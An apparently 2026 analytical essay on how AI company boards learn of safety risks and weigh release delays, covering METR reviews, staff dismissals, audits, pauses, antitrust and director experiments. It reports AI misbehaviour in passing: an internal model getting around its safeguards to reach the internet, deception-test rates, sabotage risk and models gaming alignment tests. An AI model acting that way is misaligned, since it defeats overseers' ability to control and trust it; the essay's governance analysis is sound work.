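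No public evidence shows that the board or its Safety and Security Committee knew about the dismissals in advance. The researchers addressed their letter to the committee, so its members could read the researchers' account a week after the dismissals. According to the letter, Balesni had discussed part of the work in question, an effort to get AI companies to keep their models monitorable, with "board members and the C-suite". The researchers also mention rumours about a shared "board-level memo", an allegation they say OpenAI never raised with them.

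Even if OpenAI was right about all three, their former colleagues saw people who dealt with directors and outside auditors lose their jobs for reasons the company would not explain. A cautious employee might well conclude that it is safer not to talk to directors. OpenAI could have reduced that fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may share and with whom, which the three also asked for. They also worried that the company would use their dismissal to justify limiting auditors' access. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its commitment to safety (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

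### What METR concluded from evidence the public could not see

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some passages removed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

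Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A director who read only the published report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. Under Anthropic's policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive Risk Reports, so both were probably told the main conclusions. It is not publicly known whether they received the internal version or whether anyone pointed out those examples to them. They could have read METR's review, which Anthropic had the right to veto but published without redactions.

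In March, METR (2026) had already agreed with an Anthropic conclusion while doubting the argument for it. It reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Directors deciding whether to release a model don't have that reassurance.

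METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from Anthropic's directors, who have a duty to keep it confidential.

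### The fears that reached Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described a growing gap between what the models could do and how well people could control them. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

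Two dozen sources at two rival companies are hard to dismiss as a few unhappy employees, though they are a small fraction of the companies' staff, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter.

Both companies replied to Axios, so management had heard about the fears by then. Altman and the Amodeis are directors as well as executives, but there is no public evidence that either company's outside directors had heard about the fears before the article appeared. If they had not, they would have learned from a reporter what they were supposed to learn through the companies' internal reporting.

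### An internal audit team

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett recommends that these developers set up an internal audit team, as banks and other large companies already do. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. The people who build and test models would remain responsible for the risks, risk specialists would advise and challenge them, and the auditors would check whether both groups are doing their jobs.

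To keep an internal audit team independent, the directors need to control the hiring, pay and dismissal of its head, and approve its budget and yearly plan. The auditors also need access to any document or employee without asking an executive first. Large listed companies often have such a team, but it may spend most of its time on financial controls, so the board would have to add AI safety to its duties and hire people who understand the subject.

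In the March example, the auditors could use the records of the 1,000 conversations to check that the deception tests followed the company's policy, without repeating the tests. They could then compare the results with the paper for the directors, and would probably also talk to the researcher. If they found that her suspicion about the true rate was in the appendix but had not reached the board, they could tell the audit committee in mid-February, while there was still time to delay the release.

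Schuett lists several limitations. Audits add friction because researchers must spend time explaining their work to auditors. Senior management can capture the audit team, for instance if its members hope for a promotion into management. The benefits also depend on whether the auditors can recognise bad practices, which is hard in a field where experts disagree about how to test for deception. A company could second its own researchers to the team, but they might later have to return to the managers they had criticised.

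Money is a minor obstacle to setting up an internal audit team. Twenty auditors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 0.5% of the cost of the 90-day delay. Speed is a bigger obstacle, since auditors usually plan their work a year ahead and AI companies may release several models in that time. The team would do better to check the release process continuously than to audit each model from scratch. Most companies would also be starting from very little, judging by the scores Stelling and colleagues gave them for internal audits.

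### Outside evaluators with access to directors

Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access" in October 2026, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to own no equity in the companies they assess. METR will publish its risk assessments. In September, Altman publicly promised evaluators similar access to OpenAI.

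Publication helps directors only indirectly, because a public report leaves out whatever the company redacts. To inform the board properly, the evaluators would have to send it their full findings before a release and meet the directors without management present. The board or one of its committees should also sign the evaluators' contract. Otherwise, an executive who disliked a finding could decline to renew the contract.

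Anthropic says its policy has required regular briefings for the trustees of its trust since April 2026, in addition to their powers over outside reviews. According to GovAI, the February version of the policy also requires the company to get an independent review if a model is "highly capable" and the Risk Report is "significantly redacted". But the trustees cannot vote on a release, so a warning that reaches only them still has to get to the directors.

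The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that these ties would disqualify a financial auditor, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last objection is the strongest, and a contract with the board would partly address it. The social ties are harder to fix, because the people who understand frontier models mostly know one another. METR has criticised Anthropic's reports, which is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it.

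Evaluators also face a problem that better access would not solve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. Two honest evaluators could therefore read the same evidence on the March model and give the board opposite advice. Conflicting advice would still help the directors by showing them that the question was open.

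Outside access also creates a security risk, because each additional person who can see a model's weaknesses or training methods might leak them. OpenAI's dispute with Korbak shows how easily a company and its staff can disagree about what an evaluator may know, so the contract needs to specify this in advance.

### Protected channels for staff

The researcher in the March example could also go to the directors herself. OpenAI set up a whistleblower hotline after the 2023 dismissal. In 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called on AI companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with their boards, regulators and an independent organisation.

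The most important design choice is who receives the report. If it goes to the legal or personnel department, it enters the same chain that softened the first report. It could instead go to a named outside director, a law firm hired by the board, or the internal auditors, whom Schuett suggests as a contact point for whistleblowers. The recipient also needs a deadline for passing it to the board. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to offer safety staff an anonymous internal channel and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. On that schedule, if the researcher filed her report on 10 February, the directors might not see it until the end of March, four weeks after the release.

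The law covers catastrophic dangers and violations of the law itself, so it might not protect someone who merely thinks that a 4% deception rate deserves more study. A company can promise broader protection, for example by requiring the Safety and Security Committee or its equivalent to review any dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect. OpenAI's committee would then have heard both sides in September instead of receiving a letter in October. Such a review would also delay the dismissal of someone who really had leaked secrets, although the company could suspend that person's access in the meantime.

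Anonymous hotlines offer staff limited protection. If six people ran the deception tests, their manager can probably guess which of them wrote the report. Directors would also receive complaints about pay, personal grudges and honest worries that turn out to be wrong, and somebody would have to sort them. Hotlines work best for reporting misconduct, such as management falsely claiming that a test took place. They are less suited to disagreements about what a genuine result means, which make up most safety disputes. For those, a regular private meeting between the head of safety and the outside directors would probably work better, since nobody has to accuse anyone to attend.

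### An ethics board

A company can also ask a separate group of experts, such as an AI ethics board, to advise it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design into five questions: what the ethics board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it gets.

Google announced an outside AI advisory council in 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees protested against one of the members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had a more established ethics board, but its decisions were not binding. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. The chief executive announced plans for such drones a few weeks later anyway, and nine members resigned. Axon then paused the project, so resigning had more effect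 than voting, although each member could do it only once.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Meta's social networks, is more independent. Meta funds it through a separate trust and must follow its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. An AI company could copy this by paying several years' costs in advance and agreeing not to release a model without the ethics board's consent. The company would then have a second body that could block a launch, with the same risk of slow or mistaken decisions. Executives would have little reason to accept this arrangement voluntarily.

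An advisory ethics board would cost less, but it would not have helped much in the March example. If management had sent it the same paper as the directors, its members would also have read that deception was an issue the team was monitoring. To do better, they would need the right to question researchers and see raw test results, and they would have to report to the outside directors instead of the chief executive. The ethics board would then be doing much of an internal audit team's work, probably with part-time members.

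## The cost of delay and competition between companies

Directors who hear about a danger in time still have to decide whether delaying a release is worth it, and the answer depends partly on what competitors do. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company that delays its own could lose customers without making anyone safer.

### A simple model of a delay

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A delay for extra testing costs the company C, mostly in lost revenue, and lowers the chance of a disaster by d. The disaster would cause a global loss of L. If no other company could cause the same disaster, the delay would prevent an expected loss of d × L.

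A rival may cause the disaster anyway, with probability q, so the delay makes a difference only in the remaining 1 − q of cases. The board may also count only a share k of the world's losses when it weighs them against the company's revenue. The delay is worth its cost if

k(1 − q)dL > C

Suppose the disaster would cost $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the American economy produces in a year, and the testing lowers the chance of it happening by 0.1 percentage points. The delay then prevents an expected loss of $10 billion. The delay costs the company $5 billion, more than the $2 billion in the March example.

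| What the board counts, and what rivals do | k | q | Benefit the board sees | Worth $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm; no dangerous rival | 1 | 0 | $10 billion | Yes |
| A tenth of the harm; no dangerous rival | 0.1 | 0 | $1 billion | No |
| All the harm; a rival will probably cause it anyway | 1 | 0.8 | $2 billion | No |
| A tenth of the harm; a rival will probably cause it anyway | 0.1 | 0.8 | $0.2 billion | No |

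For an ordinary corporation worth $1 trillion, k is 0.1 if the directors count only harm to the company, because the disaster can cost shareholders at most $1 trillion, a tenth of the total. The law lets these directors give up revenue for safety but does not require them to count the other nine tenths. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions, so their k should be close to 1.

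A public mission therefore raises k but doesn't change q. Even a board that counts all the harm will find this delay not worth it once q passes 50%. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust can change their own companies' priorities, but they can't slow down Google or Meta.

The relative-risk argument amounts to a claim that q is high. Nobody can measure q, but directors can ask whether a rival's disaster would replace theirs or add to it. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so if a rival's model will, withholding a second changes little. But if two companies' models break into hospitals' computers, the second set of break-ins adds to the first. A careful company then prevents its own share of the harm whatever its rival does, and q is close to zero.

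### What the model leaves out

The company may gain trust by waiting. Customers might prefer a supplier that has held back a faulty product, and staff might be more willing to stay. The cost of delay, C, would then be smaller than the lost revenue, and could even be negative.

Rivals may also respond to what a careful company does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread through competition. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a delay at Anthropic could lower q over time. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic also encourages others to race, which would raise q. Both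 effects probably exist, and it is hard to say which is larger.

A delay could also leave people less safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". A company can get some of the defensive benefit during a delay by giving the model to a few vetted security teams.

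The result also depends heavily on d, which safety teams can only guess. If the tests lowered the chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points, the benefit would be at most $1 billion, and even a board that counted all the harm and had no rivals would launch. If they lowered it by a full percentage point, the benefit would be $20 billion even with q at 0.8, and a board that counted all the harm should wait.

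### Revenue, computing and staff shares

At a fast-growing company, C can quickly reach billions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, who thought this was "not good growth" because it was only 45% more than in the previous quarter. If revenue had stayed flat that quarter, Anthropic would have taken in about $5.2 billion less. If it had then resumed growing at 45% a quarter but remained a quarter behind, the total shortfall would have reached about $24 billion over three quarters. Delaying one model would rarely stop all growth, since customers would keep using the older ones, but some customers could switch to a competitor permanently.

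Anthropic has promised to buy computing power on the assumption that this growth continues. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in commitments and expects the company to need more. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October and raised another $81.3 billion by going public, which together would cover about a quarter of the commitments. The rest has to come from future revenue or new investors. If Anthropic spread the $800 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $20 billion every three months, more than its third-quarter revenue.

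Delaying a model postpones the revenue that is supposed to pay these bills, though it does not add to them. Anthropic could easily find $5 billion, about 2% of its cash after the listing, to cover one delay. Repeated delays would be much harder to cover, because lenders and computing suppliers would start to doubt that the company could keep its other promises.

Employees also stand to lose money if investors dislike a delay, because much of their wealth is in the company's shares. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million shares, so each loses $2.4 billion on paper if the price falls by $10, although they have pledged to give most of their wealth away. An engineer with a few thousand shares and a mortgage may worry more about the same fall. The risk of such losses could make staff less patient with a cautious board, even if they all agree that the model needs more testing.

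### Paying for a delay in advance

Sharma proposes that a board work out how to pay for a delay before it approves a launch. The finance chief would model a 90-day delay and report which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to cash, revenue forecasts and staff pay. This stress test is meant to show whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis. He does not think every delay should last 90 days.

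In the March example, the finance chief would do this before the safety team had found anything wrong. Suppose she reports in December that the company can survive without the $2 billion but would owe penalties to customers with a fixed delivery date. The board could then offer those customers a delivery window from March to June, give investors a wider revenue forecast, and stop tying bonuses to the launch date. When the safety team asked in February for a three-month delay, far fewer people would have a reason to refuse.

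This lowers C, because the company avoids penalties and a missed forecast, but it cannot recover sales lost to a rival. The finance chief, who works for the chief executive, could also make any delay look ruinous. Engineers who know about a 90-day allowance might use it up on ordinary delays, leaving nothing for safety. A board could reduce that risk by requiring its own approval before anyone used the allowance.

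Sharma also wants companies to write down who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and what has to change before work resumes. Anyone who overrode a pause would have to record the reasons before the release, and bypassing a safeguard would have consequences. Business customers could negotiate for notice, and possibly the right to end their contracts, when a supplier weakens the protections it promised. This would give the supplier's sales staff a reason to defend those protections.

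### OpenAI's training pauses

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI confirmed its August 2026 pause. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. OpenAI stressed elsewhere that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

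Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns. The company's written policy may have contributed to the pause. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and according to Forlini the Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development at that point. But OpenAI also said the break-in at Hugging Face added urgency, so it is hard to tell how much the pause was due to the commitment and how much to public embarrassment.

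OpenAI announced the pause as a company decision and did not mention a vote by its directors or its Safety and Security Committee. It gave its staff more authority over later pauses. If an automated monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work. This process can stop dangerous work much faster than any board could, but it covers only individual training runs and tests.

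OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small fraction of the billions a late model could cost. OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning about its abilities.

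OpenAI had no public share price, so there is little evidence of how its investors reacted. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training again in September, this time for its most powerful models, after an internal model got around its safeguards to reach the internet. That month OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). Existing shareholders have to wait longer to sell on the stock market, which is a cost to them even without a falling share price.

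### The September calls to slow down

Staff called for a slowdown before their chief executives did. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing the frontier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of ability.

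OpenAI was discussing a slowdown while reporting that AI was speeding up the company's own work. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki hoped the industry would slow down. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

Three days later Dario Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. He asked AI companies to admit outside evaluators. He also asked democratic governments to help the companies agree on common standards and speed limits, and the United States to seek agreements with China. Altman and Musk publicly agreed within hours. Altman wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, as Wheatley reported. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also replied in support.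 Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, and President Trump objected.

These were statements by chief executives, and no company is known to have held a board vote on them. They also required the companies to give up very little at first. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators regardless of what others did, but Amodei's proposed limits depended on the whole industry, as Umoh pointed out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026). Altman accepted that safety work would make progress slower than it could be, but said that "Pacing will be well worth this cost," according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

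Investors had little to react to, since nobody had yet given up a product. Six weeks later, Anthropic's prospectus suggested that the company was less willing to wait. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development alone. He also read it as warning that the company would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI, the process Amodei wanted to limit. A company has to warn investors about anything that could hurt its business, so the prospectus may reflect legal caution more than Amodei's intentions. Still, buyers of the shares had no reason to expect a delay soon after the listing.

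### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the decision, which Amodei said Anthropic took "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

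Amodei presented the delay as the company's decision, and public accounts mention no vote by the board or the trust. Since its February 2026 policy change, Anthropic no longer promises to stop if its rivals carry on, so management was probably free to choose. It could extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January. Anthropic had already made temporary changes to its pace by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called those changes "a good first step" in an interview with Fortune (2026), but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" by all the leading companies instead of one-off decisions. The November delay is another one-off decision.

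The delay reduces Anthropic's lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, several of them senior leaders, from building models to work such as alignment and security. They join dozens who had already moved (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

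Modelling by forecasters at the AI Futures Project suggests that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is presumably small mainly because Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods, so the run that starts in January may produce a better model than one that started in November.

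Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. The forecasters expect this to matter more than delaying a training run, because the wait interrupts the use of AI to improve AI, while a delayed training run lets it continue. They estimate that if Anthropic kept up the wait while AI took over AI research, the full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants governments to require would delay it by about two months.

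A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. The staff transfers are good evidence that Anthropic wants safer models, but they don't show that it would otherwise have started pretraining in November.

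Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on the day Amodei announced the delay, to $106.45, their highest close since the listing. 정 (2026) reported in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* that the rise added about $190 billion to the company's market value. Each founder became roughly $3.5 billion richer on paper.

The delay was probably not the main reason for the rise. The shares had already gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, and the Nasdaq index rose 1.45% on the 30th, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). 정 also mentions bargain hunting, since the shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before. On the same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The news might have convinced investors that the company's models were further ahead than they had thought.

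The price is still useful evidence that a chief executive can announce a delay of this size without an immediate shareholder revolt. It is weaker evidence about the March example, where customers are already waiting for the model. Anthropic postponed a model that nobody had ordered yet, so its shareholders could reasonably believe they had lost very little.

Anthropic has also held back a product that was ready to sell. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure Claude was safe. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on sale, and became the best-known company in the field. Other companies then rushed out their own chatbots. Anthropic probably lost customers by waiting and did not prevent the race, which is what the model predicts when q is high. But the delay may also have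 given the company the reputation that later attracted many of its staff.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

A company can also give up revenue by restricting how customers use its model. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military use. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military work, and Anthropic sued.

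Amodei was the public face of the refusal, and there is no sign that his board disagreed. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused him of wanting "to try to personally control the US Military". Management was therefore the cautious party, and the pressure came from a customer with unusual power over its supplier.

The refusal put Anthropic's defence business at risk, and courts have ruled both for and against the company. The Next Web reported in October that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. The dispute evidently did not deter investors, because Anthropic's share sale in November set a record.

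Under the model, Anthropic should probably have given in. It expected another company to take over the work, and Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose. With q close to 1, the refusal prevented almost no harm. Amodei and his colleagues may have thought that a company is responsible for what its own products do, even if another company's products would do the same. They may also have cared about their reputation with staff and other customers. Either reason can justify refusing even when q is high, and a board might delay a release for similar reasons.

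### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

If all the leading companies waited together, q would fall, and C would fall too because customers would have nowhere better to go. Suppose a company has four rivals, each with an independent one-in-three chance of causing the same disaster. The chance that at least one of them causes it is about 80%, as in the third row of the table. The next table shows what happens if some rivals become safe by joining the delay.

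| Rivals that join | q | Benefit if the board counts all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | $2.0 billion |
| One | 0.70 | $3.0 billion |
| Two | 0.56 | $4.4 billion |
| Three | 0.33 | $6.7 billion |

If three of the four take part, the delay is worth its $5 billion cost even though one rival continues. An agreement therefore does not need everyone and could survive Zuckerberg's refusal. A report described by Fudan University similarly expects a pause by one laboratory to accomplish much less than a joint one. It proposes that laboratories in several countries stop together, provided each can verify what the others are doing.

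American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down. Each company may decide to slow down on its own, but the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other to hold back their next models, their customers would get weaker products for the same money.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of SpaceX's AI business). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through the public exchange of 12 September, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July staff statement as an early sign of coordination (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal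 agreement*).

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety.

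The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Several chief executives who say publicly that the industry should slow down have not necessarily promised one another anything, and Altman's clearest commitment was to admit outside evaluators, which does not make a model weaker or delay its release. Private talks would carry more legal risk for the companies. Umoh reported that Altman had suggested that leading companies were discussing collective action, and the plaintiffs would surely want to know what the companies said in those discussions.

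A good motive may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. AI companies could argue that they were agreeing on a safety standard, which courts often allow, but an agreement simply to release models later would look much more like the engineers' ban.

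Amodei had anticipated the legal problem before the lawsuit. In his September essay, he asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because a company can test its own models more thoroughly without permission but needs legal cover to discuss release dates with a rival. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

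Directors may vote for a delay after reading that a competitor has slowed down, but they should not make the delay depend on a private promise from that competitor. They also need to be careful with public promises. A company that announces it will wait if its rivals do might be setting a sensible safety policy, but a plaintiff could call the announcement an invitation to collude.

A law that applied to every company would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a regulation are not making a private agreement. In his second essay, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block the training or release of models whose safeguards are no longer adequate for their abilities. Lotz reported that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in a separate essay published the same day. Under a law covering every company, a board could insist on three more months of testing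 without giving its American rivals a head start.

An American law would still not cover companies in other countries. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is enough time for several delays like Anthropic's. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China.

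## Evidence from experiments and other industries

A board may decide against a delay even when it has the legal right to order one and the company can afford it. AI companies haven't existed long enough to show how often that happens, but researchers have studied similar choices in role-playing exercises, an experiment with real directors and the records of company sales, with mostly discouraging results.

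### The Panalba experiments

In 1969 the American drug company Upjohn faced a ban on Panalba, an antibiotic that provided 12% of its income in the United States. *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (Armstrong, 1977) describes a role-playing exercise for management students and executives based on the company's decision. Almost 2,000 people in ten countries took part.

Each group played Upjohn's board and had 45 minutes to decide. The players read that Panalba caused an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, and that competitors sold equally good drugs at about the same price without serious side effects. An independent scientific panel had unanimously recommended banning the drug. Each group could recall it at once, choose one of three compromises that kept it on sale for a while, or keep selling it and use lawyers and politicians to block the ban.

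Armstrong gave 57 of the groups no instructions about whom a board should serve. None of them recalled the drug, and 79% tried to block the ban, as Upjohn had. Yet when he asked 71 people about Upjohn's decision in a questionnaire, 97% called it irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have made it if they had been chairman. People apparently approve decisions when acting as board members, even in a role-play, that they would condemn as outsiders.

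Other groups were told the board's duty. Some read that the board had resolved to represent shareholders, and saw what each option would cost shareholders. Others read that the board must consider everyone who contributed to the company, and also saw the costs to customers and employees. In Armstrong's invented figures, a recall cost shareholders $16 million more than blocking the ban but spared customers $33.8 million in illness and death. In another version, representatives of customers, employees, suppliers and the local community held four of the seven board seats.

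| The board's duty | Groups | Tried to block the ban | Compromised | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| To shareholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| To everyone who contributes to the company | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Other groups have their own directors | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Telling players to serve shareholders changed almost nothing, presumably because they already assumed that was a board's job. The broader duty had a large effect but mostly produced compromises. Even with a customers' representative present, 71% of groups left a deadly drug on sale for at least a while.

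Armstrong also found that neither half of the broader version worked alone. Groups that saw the costs to customers but had no stated duty behaved no better than groups that saw only financial figures. A new duty without those costs did not help much either. OpenAI's directors have a duty to put the mission first on safety, but if their board papers describe the deception tests in the March example as an issue the team is monitoring, they have the duty without the information about harm that accompanied it in the experiment.

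The players could not harm real customers or lose real money, and some may have acted the way they thought a hard-headed board would. Most were students, although the 15 groups of older managers with no stated duty behaved similarly, with 73% trying to block the ban. When Armstrong gave customers and other interested groups their own directors, the new members replaced two of the three players whose instructions favoured Panalba, so the vote might have shifted even if nobody had represented customers.

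Upjohn's board had fewer excuses than an AI company's would. The experts were unanimous, and rivals' products were safe, so a recall would have prevented the deaths rather than shifted them to another company. An AI company's directors can usually find a rival whose model looks equally dangerous and an expert who thinks the tests prove little. But their company would lose only three months of revenue, while Upjohn had to give up its product for good. Armstrong's results therefore give reason to expect boards to prefer a compromise, such as a release to selected customers, to either extreme.

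### Real directors and an unregulated toxin

Rose (2007), in *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility*, ran an experiment with 34 active directors of Fortune 200 companies, who had served on an average of six boards each. Rose recruited them at a training seminar and asked them to make two decisions.

One decision was whether to cut down some of the last old-growth forest in Oregon, which a temporary gap in federal rules made legal. The other was about a plastics factory that released two toxins. New rules limited the first toxin. University studies had found the second equally dangerous to human health, but no agency regulated it, and controlling it would reduce profits every year for the foreseeable future.

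Rose told half the directors to decide as board members of a listed corporation and the other half as partners in a private firm. Only two of the 17 board members voted to control the unregulated toxin, compared with 14 of the 17 partners. One board member and seven partners voted to keep the forest.

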